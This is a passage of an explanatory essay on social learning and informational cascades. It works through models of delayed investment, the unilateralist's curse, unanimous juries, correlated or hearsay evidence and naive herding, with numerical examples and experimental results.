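| --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium with delay | 58% | 30% |
| Rule that maximises their joint gain | 47% | 10% |

Under the better rule, both people would decide immediately and accept slightly unfavourable odds, because a success benefits them both. In equilibrium, neither considers the other's benefit.

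People can also invest too much when one is much better informed than the other. When the better-informed person is at her most optimistic, she will wait only if the other is likely to invest soon. A poorly informed person who would invest on any evidence may then have to invest at a faster rate, and eventually invests for certain if nobody else does. The better-informed person becomes less and less likely to invest, even though she still expects a profit. Wagner calls this driving out the well informed. The poorly informed bear most of the cost of the excess investment.

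### A rush or a long wait

Delay can lead to a cascade or to the truth, even with the same people, signals and rewards. *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing* (Hauser, Murto and Välimäki, 2023) models a large number of people with bounded signals who choose between two options whenever they like. A correct choice earns 1, which loses value with time, and an incorrect choice earns 0. In the "rush equilibrium", one person moves first and everyone else immediately copies her.

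In the other equilibrium, long quiet periods alternate with bursts of activity. People with the strongest evidence occasionally act, and each act may prompt others with strong evidence to follow. Some bursts fade and leave the remaining people as uncertain as before. Eventually, one burst reveals the state almost perfectly, and nearly everyone makes the right choice.

How long this takes depends on people's willingness to wait. Suppose all signals have accuracy p, the two options are equally likely to be right, and rewards lose value at a rate r. Let λ be the rate at which the truth comes out. A person who acts now expects p. By waiting, she loses rp per unit of time, but gains 1 − p if the truth comes out. She is indifferent between the two when

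λ = rp / (1 − p)

If p = 0.7 and r is 5% a year, λ is 0.117, so the truth takes an average of about eight and a half years to come out. Being certain to be right after such a wait is worth exactly 0.7 today. A person who joins the rush is right 70% of the time, so neither equilibrium gives her more than she could get by acting alone at once. People without the strongest evidence gain from the slow equilibrium, because they can wait for those with better evidence to act.

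In this symmetric case, a newcomer cannot infer which option is right from how long everyone has waited, even after five years. The next act is equally likely to favour either option, so the social belief stays at one half until a burst begins.

### Why some delays end in cascades

A delay leads to a cascade when, after the first act, the others' choices and their timing no longer depend on their own evidence. In Zhang's model, everyone follows at once whatever their signals, so those signals are never revealed. Lea's forecast still depended on her own number after Kit had spoken, because her choice was responsive in Ali's sense. In Wagner's model, the followers' evidence no longer matters once somebody invests, because the outcome settles the question.

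A cascade forms more easily when people have only two options, but it isn't inevitable. In the slow equilibrium of Hauser and colleagues, people keep waiting after the first few acts because they expect others' choices to remain informative. If they expected everyone to copy the first mover, waiting would teach them nothing, so they would act right away too. As in Chamley and Gale's model, information can't be both fast and precise, because everyone would then prefer to wait for it. Hauser and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the information externality, not to the small number of options.

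### Can better reasoning prevent a cascade?

The muddy children reach the truth by reasoning about one another's reasoning, so perhaps people in a queue could escape a cascade in the same way. Baltag, Christoff and colleagues (2013), in *Logical Models of Informational Cascades*, test this idea in a formal logic that represents beliefs about others' beliefs at every level. One urn contains two white balls and one black, and another contains two black and one white. Someone picks an urn at random. People take turns to draw a ball from it in private, put it back, and write on a board which urn they think it is. Anyone who is undecided follows her own ball.

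In this logic, a public announcement removes every possibility in which it would have been false, just as a silent round does in the children's puzzle. If the first two people both guess the mostly white urn, everyone can remove the possibility that either drew a black ball. The third person is then in Carol's position and makes the same guess whichever ball she draws, so her guess does not remove any possibilities.

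From then on, the number of possibilities doubles with every draw, because nobody can tell what anyone else drew. After the tenth draw there are 512, where there would have been two if everyone had shown her ball. Baltag and colleagues prove that everyone goes on making the same guess, whether they use Bayes' rule or just count the pieces of evidence on each side. By this point it is common knowledge that a cascade has formed, but knowing this gives nobody any new evidence about the urn.

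The proof concerns one example with a fixed order, so it shows only that perfect reasoning sometimes fails to prevent a cascade. The children succeed because each would have answered differently if fewer foreheads had been muddy, whereas the others can infer nothing from the third guess at the urn.

As in Lee's setting, a richer announcement would prevent the cascade here. The third person could write down her probability, 0.89 after a white ball or 0.67 after a black one, or show the ball. It would also help if some people ignored the board and guessed from their own ball alone, although those people would be wrong more often. Baltag and colleagues doubt that full sharing is realistic outside such simple cases, since people may not know which of their experiences are relevant. They note that cascades can still form when people share only part of their evidence.

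## Should you act alone when anyone could have acted and nobody has?

When Carol joined a cascade, her choice affected others only through what they could learn from it. But sometimes one person's act decides the outcome for everyone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon it is widely known.

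Even if all the scientists want what is best for the world and disagree only about whether publishing would achieve it, the group is more likely to publish something harmful than any one of them would be alone. Only one person has to badly overestimate the benefits for it to be published. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose the true value of publishing is −1, where 0 means it makes no difference. Each scientist's estimate is the true value plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each scientist then has a 16% chance of thinking that publishing would do good. If everyone with a positive estimate acts, the chance that somebody publishes is about 50% with four scientists and 97% with twenty. A good project is much less likely to be wrongly held back, because every scientist would have to think it harmful. If the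 true value were +1, this would happen less than once in a thousand times with four scientists.

Each person in this example is as likely to estimate too low as too high, so nobody is biased. But the highest estimate decides the outcome. That estimate tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows, even though the average estimate gets closer to it.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a project, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. The most pessimistic member then decides the outcome, so the group blocks too many projects.

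### Judging a project as its most optimistic supporter

Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, the winner's curse. Suppose an oil field would be worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a rough estimate of how much oil it holds. The bidder with the highest estimate wins, and has probably overestimated. A careful bidder therefore asks what the field would be worth if her estimate were the highest, and lowers her bid accordingly. The main difference is that the winner of an auction bears the loss from her own mistake, whereas a scientist's mistake may harm everyone.

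Bostrom and colleagues propose the same remedy for the scientists. Each should judge the project as if she were the most optimistic and everyone else had decided against it. Her choice affects the outcome only if nobody else publishes, so she can ignore the possibility that somebody else will.

To see how much caution this requires, suppose the values of possible projects also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A high estimate is then partly luck, and a person working alone should expect the true value to be half her estimate. With two people, the best rule they can share is to act only on estimates above 0.54. Someone whose estimate is exactly 0.54 would expect a value of 0.27 on her own evidence. If she also supposes that the other person's estimate is below 0.54, the expected value falls to zero, so she is indifferent between acting and not acting.

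With four people, the threshold rises to about 1. If all four use this threshold, the chance that somebody acts on a project worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. But they also miss a project worth +1 about 6% of the time, up from almost never. To find the threshold, each person needs to know how many others could act, how good their evidence is and what rule they follow. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such calculations will often be infeasible.

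### What if everyone reasons this way?

Political scientists had already studied this kind of reasoning in juries. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, any juror can prevent a conviction, so her vote matters only when all the others vote to convict. A juror whose own evidence suggests innocence should therefore consider why the others were all persuaded, and she may vote to convict anyway. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that a unanimity rule can therefore lead to many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. Larger juries may convict innocent people more often.

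*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies its model to the scientists. Suppose 15 scientists each have a private signal that is correct with probability 0.75. Before anyone sees a signal, publishing is equally likely to be good or bad. The possible gain equals the possible loss, so publishing is worthwhile if it is more likely to be good than bad. The scientists must decide at the same time, without talking to each other.

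One of them, Mia, has a good signal. If the other 14 act whenever their signals are good, then in the decisive case all 14 had bad signals. Mia's good signal cancels one of these and leaves 13, so the probability that publishing is good is about 1 in 1.6 million, and she should stay silent. "Follow your own signal" is therefore not an equilibrium, because a person who expects the others to follow it does better by not following it.

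But the others can work this out too. If they all stay silent whatever their signals, Mia learns nothing from their silence, just as universal refusal is uninformative when refusals are hidden. Her probability is then 0.75, so she should publish. So universal silence isn't an equilibrium either, as long as a good signal alone would justify acting. If people needed to be 80% sure, it would be an equilibrium, because nobody would act on a single good signal.

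The regress ends when each person with a good signal acts only some of the time. Let z be the probability that she does. For Mia to be indifferent, the silence of the other 14 must exactly cancel her good signal:

0.75/0.25 × ((1 − 0.75z) / (1 − 0.25z))¹⁴ = 1

This gives a z of about 15%. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also note that when several people have signals of this accuracy, each should act on a good signal only some of the time, and less often in a larger group. As with Dana and Eric, nobody has to toss a coin to decide when to act. If some good signals are stronger than others, people can act only on the strongest, as with the thresholds above.

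The table compares this equilibrium with other ways the 15 scientists could decide. The last column is for the case where good and bad projects are equally common.

| Rule | Chance that a bad project goes ahead | Chance that a good project doesn't | Overall chance of a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone acts on a good signal | 99% | Almost 0% | 49% |
| Each acts on a good signal about 15% of the time | 43% | 18% | 30% |
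| One agreed person follows her own signal | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Rational caution more than halves the risk from bad projects, but the group still makes more mistakes than a single member would alone. Larger groups do no better. When everyone uses the same equilibrium rule, the overall chance of a mistake is 27% for three people and approaches 31% for very large groups. More people bring more evidence, but each must be more reluctant to act on it, and most of the evidence stays hidden. In the jury version, failing to act on a good project corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant. With these numbers, that happens 11% of the time with three jurors and 18% with fifteen.

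Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that the best rule that identical people can share without communicating is always an equilibrium, so nobody can improve the expected outcome by departing from it alone. But when the rule involves chance, one person can depart from it without making the expected outcome worse. If the other 14 scientists act on good signals 15% of the time, Mia does equally well on average by publishing or by staying silent. The theory describes how often people in her position should act, but she has no reason under it to prefer either choice. If they all chose to publish because of this, the outcome would be the one in the first row of the table.

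Armstrong adds that people might do even better if they could take different roles. Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately arbitrary example (the third row of the table), in which only the tallest person able to act may do so. The rule works because nobody else can act on their optimism, but it also makes no use of what the others know.

### Supposing silence and seeing it

Mia doesn't change her mind about the project when she supposes that the others will stay silent. Given her good signal, she still thinks publishing is 75% likely to be good, and she would accept a side bet at those odds. She focuses on the decisive case only because that is when her choice matters.

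If she then learns that the other 14 had their chance and stayed silent, her belief falls to 50% in the equilibrium above. But her best choice doesn't change, because she has already allowed for their silence. If she became even more cautious, she would be counting the same evidence twice.

Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, prove a general version of this result for votes that require unanimity. Leaving aside cases in which the proposal could never pass, the equilibria are essentially the same whether people vote all at once or vote in turn and see the earlier votes. This holds even if some people are better informed than others. For the scientists, staying silent is like voting for a proposal not to publish, which passes only if everybody supports it. A scientist who decides last and sees the other 14 stay silent sees what she would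 have assumed if she had decided without knowing their choices.

Carol's choice, by contrast, determined only her own outcome. Before she saw Ann's and Bob's choices, she had no reason to assume anything about them, so seeing them could change her decision.

The others' silence can still change Mia's decision if she learns something new about who could have acted. Suppose each of the 14 others had a 50% chance of knowing about the discovery. In equilibrium, a person who knows about it and has a good signal then acts 29% of the time instead of 15%, and a bad project is exactly as likely to go ahead as before. If Mia finds out that all 14 knew and stayed silent, her probability that publishing is good falls to 22%, and she should stay silent too. If she finds out that none of them knew, the probability is 75%, and she should publish.

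Most people find it much harder to draw conclusions from other people's inaction when they have to imagine it than when they can see it. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, tested this difference in a voting experiment. Each participant voted with two computers on whether a hidden ball was red or blue, and earned money if the majority was right. Participants knew that both computers would vote red if the ball was red, and that each might vote either way if it was blue. A participant's vote could change the majority only when the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so blue was always the best vote.

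When participants saw the computers' votes before choosing, only 22% failed to draw the right conclusion from a disagreement. The researchers then asked those who had succeeded to decide without seeing the votes, and 79% of them failed. So a group can't safely assume that its members will reason from the decisive case, even if that reasoning is correct.

### Deferring to the group

The 15 scientists wouldn't need this reasoning if they could talk. They all want the same outcome, so they could tell one another their signals and follow the majority. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) makes a related point in reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer. When the jury model allows for communication or mistrials, then under general conditions jurors do best by voting according to their own evidence, and unanimous verdicts produce fewer errors than any other voting rule.

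Bostrom and colleagues recommend a more general principle of conformity. When any member of a group could act or block a project alone, each should become less willing to do so, until the group is no longer biased towards either. People can follow the principle by sharing their evidence or by asking what they could infer if their own choice decided the outcome. They can also keep their own opinion but defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote in what they do. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines.

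Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can't consult one another imagine a vote and act only if a majority of those able to act would probably be in favour. This wouldn't help the 15 scientists. Mia, who has a good signal, should think it 75% likely that most of the 15 signals are good. Everyone else with a good signal would also expect to win the vote, so they would all publish, and a bad project would go ahead 99% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues do say that the most optimistic people must realise that they are unusually optimistic. They could learn this from a real vote, but they would have to know it already for an imagined vote to work.

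The choice of voters matters too. If only those able to act can vote, the result may be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. People the project would affect may also have a moral claim to a vote. But if the decision is whether to reveal a dangerous discovery, the scientists can't properly consult outsiders without revealing it.

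### Does conformity suppress useful dissent?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their principle in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this would do more harm than good. In the 2013 version of the paper, they also discuss Galileo and call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply he should have obeyed the Church.

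"The Unilateralist's Curse" replies that people may remember successful lone actors better than failed ones. Other pressures may also have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse helped by offsetting them. The 2013 version acknowledges that if those pressures still exist, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that good opportunities nobody has taken still exist, because people conform by reflex, stay loyal to their friends and punish dissenters, and because better ways of doing things are hard to find. In Hornbein's view, a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. Hornbein adds that people already understand the dangers well where caution matters, as with weapons technology, so anyone who wants to stop a project should argue about its specific harms.

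This is a good objection to a rule of holding back whenever others have held back, but reasoning from the decisive case takes the stakes into account. Suppose a good project would gain ten times as much as a bad one would lose. In the equilibrium for 15 people, a person with a good signal acts 39% of the time. The group misses fewer than one good project in a hundred, though it also goes ahead with 78% of the bad ones. If history's successful dissenters brought gains on that scale, the same reasoning would have supported a lot of independent action.

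It also matters why the others were silent. If Ellsberg's colleagues would have kept quiet out of fear or loyalty whatever the merits of a leak, their silence gave him little reason to doubt his own judgement. Hornbein's worry still applies in practice, because people who can't do the full calculation may defer to the majority.

Deference can also damage the evidence a group relies on. The majority vote in the table works so well because it combines 15 independent signals. If people feel pressure to think alike, their agreement is much weaker evidence. A commenter on Hornbein's essay therefore recommends that people form their own views independently but rely on many people's views when choosing important actions. Bostrom and colleagues likewise want people to defer in their actions while remaining free to disagree.

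Before holding back, a person should also check that her act would settle the matter. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug but whose screening also flags possible side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on for further testing, because many later stages exist to catch such dangers. Similarly, most entrepreneurs will probably fail, but society benefits when they try ideas that most people think are worthless.

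Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where nobody may be ready to stop a mistake. Governments in the 1920s had little ability to detect or control pollution, so in his view the designer of leaded petrol should have taken far more care before releasing it.

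## What changes when others' evidence or aims only partly match yours?

The 15 scientists all wanted the same outcome, and each had independent evidence. But house buyers may have hired the same surveyor, and a house that is too small for one buyer may suit another. Similarly, a donated kidney can match one patient's tissue but not another's. The examples below show how much less a person should infer from others in such cases, again assuming even starting odds and signals that are correct 70% of the time.

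### Evidence from the same source

Suppose Ann and Bob each act on a good signal without seeing what the other does, and Carol sees that both acted. With probability r, Bob's signal is only a copy of Ann's, perhaps because they read the same report. Otherwise it is independent. The likelihood ratio of the two acts is then

7/3 × (r + 0.7(1 − r)) / (r + 0.3(1 − r))

Carol has a bad signal of her own, which multiplies the odds by 3/7.

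| Chance r that Bob's signal copies Ann's | Likelihood ratio of the two acts | Probability of a good project, given Carol's bad signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 2.43 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.50 |

As long as r is below 1, Carol should act despite her bad signal, so a cascade starts as it would with independent evidence. But the evidence supporting the cascade gets weaker as r rises, and the people behind Carol can't tell this from her choice. The row for r = 0.5 matches Carol's position in the coin-toss model, where Bob copied Ann's choice half the time if his own signal was bad. It makes no difference to Carol whether Bob copied Ann's choice or Ann's source.

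Carol's own evidence may also overlap with Ann's. If their signals disagree, neither can be a copy of the other, so Carol can treat them as independent. If they agree, they may share a source. With an even chance of that, Ann's act and Carol's good signal together justify a probability of 0.75, instead of the 0.84 they would justify if the signals were independent.

Beyond a certain point, agreement among more people can be weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone relied on the same report and a 50% chance that their signals were independent. The likelihood ratio in favor of the project being good is 3.19 if three people all act, but only 2.43 if ten do. Even for a good project, ten independent signals would all be good just 3% of the time, so unanimity among ten people suggests that they all read the same report.

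### Different aims

Now suppose all the signals are independent but people want different things. Let m be the chance that another person's best choice is the same as Carol's. Otherwise, his best choice is the opposite of hers. He acts if his signal suggests the project suits him. If the project is good for Carol, he acts with probability 0.7m + 0.3(1 − m), and if it is bad for her, he acts with probability 0.3m + 0.7(1 − m).

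At m = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so his act is as informative to Carol as a signal of accuracy 0.62. Two such acts have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.66, which barely outweighs a bad signal of her own and leaves her probability at 0.53. At m = 0.75, the ratio is 2.25 and her probability is 0.49, so she follows her own signal. The switch happens at about m = 0.76.

With m = 0.75, it takes three acts to persuade Carol. She uses her own evidence for longer, but the cascade that eventually starts is less reliable than one among people who share her aims. Three acts put the social belief at 0.77, whereas two would put it at 0.84 if both people certainly shared Carol's aims and followed their own signals.

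These figures assume that each person's aims differ from Carol's independently. If everyone ahead of her belongs to one group, and there is a 20% chance that this group wants the opposite of what she does, their acts can never have a likelihood ratio above 0.8/0.2, or 4, because even a million of them could be right about a project that is wrong for her. With a bad signal, she should never be more than 63% sure that the project is right for her. If she knew each person's aims, she would lose no evidence, because an act by someone with the opposite aim would count as one bad signal.

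### Everyone uses their evidence and nobody learns

When people know the mix of aims but can't tell who wants what, learning can stop without a cascade. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning and illustrate it with drivers on a Texas highway. Suppose 70% of them are going to Houston and 30% to Dallas. In state H, the high road is right for Houston and the low road for Dallas. In state L, the reverse is true. Each driver has a private signal about the state and can see which road earlier drivers took, but not where they were going.

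The drivers may end up in separate herds, with everyone bound for Houston on one road and everyone bound for Dallas on the other. Or the social belief may reach a point where each road gets the same share of drivers whichever state is true. The traffic then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the next driver learns nothing from it.

In one version of the model, a driver who takes the right road gains 1 in either state if bound for Houston, but 2 in state H and 1 in state L if bound for Dallas. The private signal x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in state H, but has density 1.5 − x in state L, so low values are more common there. When the social belief in H is 0.375, the drivers choose as follows.

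| Drivers | Share taking the low road in state H | Share taking the low road in state L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound for Houston (70%) | 90% | 94.5% |
| Bound for Dallas (30%) | 70% | 59.5% |
| All | 84% | 84% |

Both groups respond to their evidence. In state L, the low road is right for Houston, so more Houston drivers and fewer Dallas drivers take it. There are fewer Dallas drivers, but they respond more strongly, so the two effects cancel exactly.

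If this process starts from even odds, learning stops at the confounding point one third of the time in state H and 56% of the time in state L. Otherwise, all the Houston drivers end up on the high road and all the Dallas drivers on the low one, which is wrong for everybody if the state is L. The social belief also tends to return to that point after small disturbances, so the outcome doesn't depend on a coincidence in the numbers.

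No herd forms here. Each type of person goes on splitting between the two options forever, as Smith and Sørensen say in their summary. Confounding requires at least two groups with opposed preferences, and when signals take only a few values, as in the examples with accuracy 0.7, it occurs only by coincidence. But it can occur with unbounded signals if the opposed groups' preferences differ enough. Very strong private signals guarantee that people eventually learn the truth when they share aims, but not when their aims conflict.

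People who share the same aims can also fail to learn from others if they see how others fared but not what those others chose. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) gives the example of a parent who knows how many local children are ill but not how many were vaccinated. Suppose a highly infectious disease infects 50% of unvaccinated children and 10% of vaccinated ones, and a milder disease infects 20% and 5%. If 90% of parents vaccinate against the first disease and 40% against the second, 14% of children fall ill in both cases. The parent can't tell from this figure whether the disease is dangerous and most children are vaccinated, or mild and most are not.

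Better private information makes this problem worse. When parents' private signals are weak, nearly all parents follow the public evidence, so others can predict their choices and learn from the results. When the signals are accurate, vaccination rates differ more between the two states and are harder for an outsider to guess. Danenberg and Wolitzky prove that learning succeeds from almost any starting belief when private signals are noisy enough, but can fail for a range of starting beliefs when they are accurate. People's long-run gains therefore fall as private signals improve, then rise again once the signals are so good that nobody needs to learn from others.

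### An obstacle that stops everyone

As with the house that the estate agent may never have advertised, suppose there is a probability of one half that nobody could act on a project, here because the authorities had suspended permits. Otherwise, n people each decided separately on signals of accuracy 0.7. The likelihood ratio of their silence is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3ⁿ) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ)

The table compares this with a case where each person independently had an even chance of being able to act, as in the example of the three silent people. The last two columns assume the buyer's own signal is good.

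| Silent people | Likelihood ratio, shared obstacle | Likelihood ratio, independent obstacles | Probability of a good project, shared obstacle | Probability of a good project, independent obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

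When the obstacle is shared, the buyer learns less about the project's quality from ten silent people than from one. If all ten could have acted, there is a 97% chance that at least one would have, even if the project was bad. Their silence therefore raises the probability of the obstacle from 50% to 99%, compared with 67% after one silent person. Permits are equally likely to be suspended for good and bad projects, so a probable suspension is not evidence about quality.

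If the authorities had withheld permits from 60% of bad projects and only 40% of good ones, the silence of a very large crowd would have a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The silence would be evidence only about whether there was an obstacle, no matter how large the crowd was.

The buyer should also ask why the obstacle isn't stopping her. If her being able to act now means that permits were available all along, then the others could have acted too, and each one's silence counts as a bad signal. If the authorities lifted the suspension last week, the silence before then should hardly worry her.

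### Counting the same evidence twice

People may overlook all of this and treat each choice as separate evidence. In the example where Bob's signal was certainly a copy of Ann's, Carol would then think the project 70% likely to be good when the right figure is 50%. The naive observers described earlier make a similar mistake when they assume that each person ahead of them relied only on a private signal. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) attribute this to limited attention. They think people fail to think through where others' beliefs came from, rather than actively believing that everyone else is too unsophisticated to learn from others.

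The mistake gives early signals far too much weight. Where choices fully reveal beliefs, the tenth person counts the first signal 256 times and her own signal once. Eyster and Rabin therefore think researchers may have focused too much on how people weigh their own signals against everyone else's. Whether the group eventually learns the truth depends more on how people weigh early signals against later ones.

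A naive person can do better by seeing fewer earlier choices. *Naive Herding* (Eyster and Rabin, 2008) shows that her mistake does no harm when each person sees only the choice immediately before hers. She is wrong about where her predecessor's belief came from, but she reads the belief correctly and has no earlier choices to count again. If each person sees two earlier choices, the group can become certain of something false, and the risk grows with the number of choices each person sees. Rational people who know how everyone reasons still learn the truth in such a group, however few of them there are.

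Naive people may also stop collecting evidence. In another version of the model, the state occasionally changes, and each person can pay to learn the current state. Others see her choice but not whether she paid. Rational people check again once the last check is too old. Naive people assume that everyone before them paid, so they don't pay. If the state changes rarely enough, they can be almost certain they know it when their chance of being right is barely above one half.

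### When others' enthusiasm is bad news

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a person sometimes has to move her own belief away from others' beliefs. *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2013) describes a tourist who sees locals queuing outside a café and later learns that the local newspaper gave it top marks. The good review may lower her opinion of the café.

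Suppose the tourist can tell exactly how confident two of the locals are, and each is as confident as someone with two good signals. They decided separately, but both had read the newspaper review. If the review was as strong as one good signal, each local must have had one more of their own, which makes three in total. If it was as strong as three, each local must have had one bad signal, and the total falls to one. If it was as strong as five, each must have had three bad signals, which leaves a net total of one bad signal. The tourist should then eat elsewhere, even though the review and both locals favour the café.

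The tourist adds the two locals' beliefs and subtracts the review, because both locals have already used it. When choices reveal beliefs and people can work out all the evidence they need, a person needs to subtract like this exactly when she sees two people who used the same earlier source but didn't see each other, and she sees that source too. In an ordinary queue, each person has seen everyone ahead of her, so a newcomer can follow the last person and ignore the rest. More generally, the published version of *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* concludes that a rational person imitates, on net, at most one person in any connected group, as the tourist does by adding two beliefs and subtracting one.

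The earlier example with six people in two groups of three works the same way. If all six say that a project is 60% likely to be good, a rational newcomer puts the probability at about 23%. In *Rational Observational Learning*, Eyster and Rabin (2011) also construct a setting, which they admit is contrived, where such reversals are almost inevitable. In every round, four people receive weak signals and a fifth is known to receive none, and each sees only the previous round's choices. Suppose the fifth person's choice shows that the evidence before that round was two signals in favour, but the other four each choose as if it were only one. All four must have just received bad signals, so the total evidence is now two signals against. The chance that this eventually happens approaches certainty as the signals get weaker.

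Their medical example is more realistic. Doctors can see which medicines earlier doctors prescribed, but not whether the patients recovered. A good medicine cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. A doctor who has had one success with a new medicine should abandon it after six failures. Suppose 31 later doctors have used the medicine on at least two patients each, but none used it long enough to show that they had a success of their own. The next doctor should still abandon it after six failures, because those 31 may only have been imitating the first.

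Rational doctors eventually settle on a good medicine. Naive doctors treat each colleague's prescription as evidence of a new success, so they may keep prescribing a bad medicine even after hundreds of their own patients have died. If most medicines are bad and each doctor sees few patients, naive doctors will almost certainly settle permanently on a bad one.

Eyster and Rabin's example is mercury, the leading treatment for syphilis from the 16th century to the early 20th. They think it very unlikely that mercury did more good than harm, but concede that this is remarkably hard to prove even now. The history therefore illustrates their model but doesn't test it. Doctors also had a mistaken theory of how mercury worked, which could have misled them even if they had never watched one another.

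### Unlearning the truth

In the medical example, naive doctors go wrong because of a misleading early success. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2015), in *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning*, show that people can also go wrong when the early evidence is excellent. In their model, each generation is large and sees only the previous generation's choices.

Suppose investment A is worth either 4 or 1, and investment B either 2 or 0, with all four combinations equally likely. When people rely only on their private signals, the share who choose A grows with its advantage over B.

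| Value of A | Value of B | Share who choose A on their own signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 90% |
| 4 | 2 | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 40% |

The percentages are invented, but they follow the pattern that Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin assume. Suppose A is worth 4 and B is worth 2. About 70% of the first generation choose A. The second generation infers both values correctly from this, and everyone in it chooses A. The third generation sees that everyone chose A and naively thinks that each person relied on a private signal. If that were true, no pair of values would make unanimity likely, but 4 and 0 would come closest. If the third generation sees 100 people all choose A, it will think that 4 and 0 are about 80 billion times as likely as 4 and 2. It becomes convinced that B is worthless, and so does every later generation.

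Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin call a combination such as 4 and 2 an abandoned state, because people come to disbelieve it even when it is true. The investors still choose the better investment, but they overestimate how much better it is. They may put all their money into it when they should have spread the risk, or queue for hours for something only slightly better than the alternative. These losses can leave them worse off than if they had decided alone.

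The error can do more damage when people have different aims. Suppose most patients will try an unproven treatment only if they are fairly confident it works, but a desperate minority will try something whatever the evidence. There are many treatments, and none is fully effective. The second generation learns this, so most patients abstain and the desperate all choose the least bad option. The next generation thinks the desperate patients chose independently. With so many treatments, it seems very unlikely that they would all have picked the same one unless it worked. Eventually everyone takes it, including patients who would have been better off with no treatment.

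A rational person would notice that the desperate patients all had the same evidence, and that their choice shows only which treatment is best for someone who will take one anyway. Carol had to allow for the same two problems separately, in Bob's copied signal and in people whose aims differed from hers.

### Telling evidence from hearsay

If two colleagues recommend a new coffee shop, but one has only heard about it from the other, the secondhand recommendation adds almost no information. Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* to introduce experiments on whether people correct for this kind of dependence between sources. Participants imagined they had landed on one of two planets. On Planet Blue, two thirds of the fish were blue and the rest red, and on Planet Red the proportions were reversed. Over ten rounds,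 each participant occasionally caught a fish and saw how confident two others, B and C, were about which planet they were on.

In the first experiment, 146 people each played with two simulated partners, B and C, whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers swapped the colours at random between participants but reported the results as if everyone had caught one red fish, B's answers had favoured blue and C's had favoured red. When participants learned that C could see B's answers, they should have inferred that C had caught enough red fish to outweigh B's influence. The evidence as a whole then pointed to Planet Red, but only 34% chose it in the last round.

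Participants took some account of who had seen whom. Averaged over all ten rounds, those who knew that C could see B leaned further towards red than those who knew nothing about the connection. But when Fränken and colleagues compared each person's answers with several models, a naive model, in which people take both partners' answers at face value, fitted 48% of participants best. A rational model, in which people correct for the connection, fitted 24% best. Both models included a tendency to repeat one's previous answer, which the researchers added after collecting the data.

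In the second experiment, groups of three real people played together, and everyone knew who could see whose answers. In the groups where C could see B, the naive model fitted 13 of the 21 participants who watched both others (62%), and the rational model fitted 2 (10%). The exact shares are uncertain with so few participants, but the direction matches the first experiment.

Participants in these experiments had to estimate probabilities, and some may have found that difficult whether or not they noticed the connection. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) removed this difficulty by asking people only to add numbers. Each participant saw a private number and everyone's earlier answers, and had to state the sum of her own number and the private numbers of everyone before her. When people answered one at a time, they only had to add their number to the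 last answer, and 75% did so.

In another version, four people answered at once in each period. Someone in the third period had to add her own number to the four answers from the second period, then subtract three times the total from the first period, because each of the four second-period answers already included that total. Participants made the necessary kind of subtraction in 35% of the clearest cases and 16% of cases overall. In most games, the final answers were at least ten times as far from zero as they should have been, and on average participants would have earned more by ignoring everyone before them and stating their own number.

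## How easily does a cascade break?

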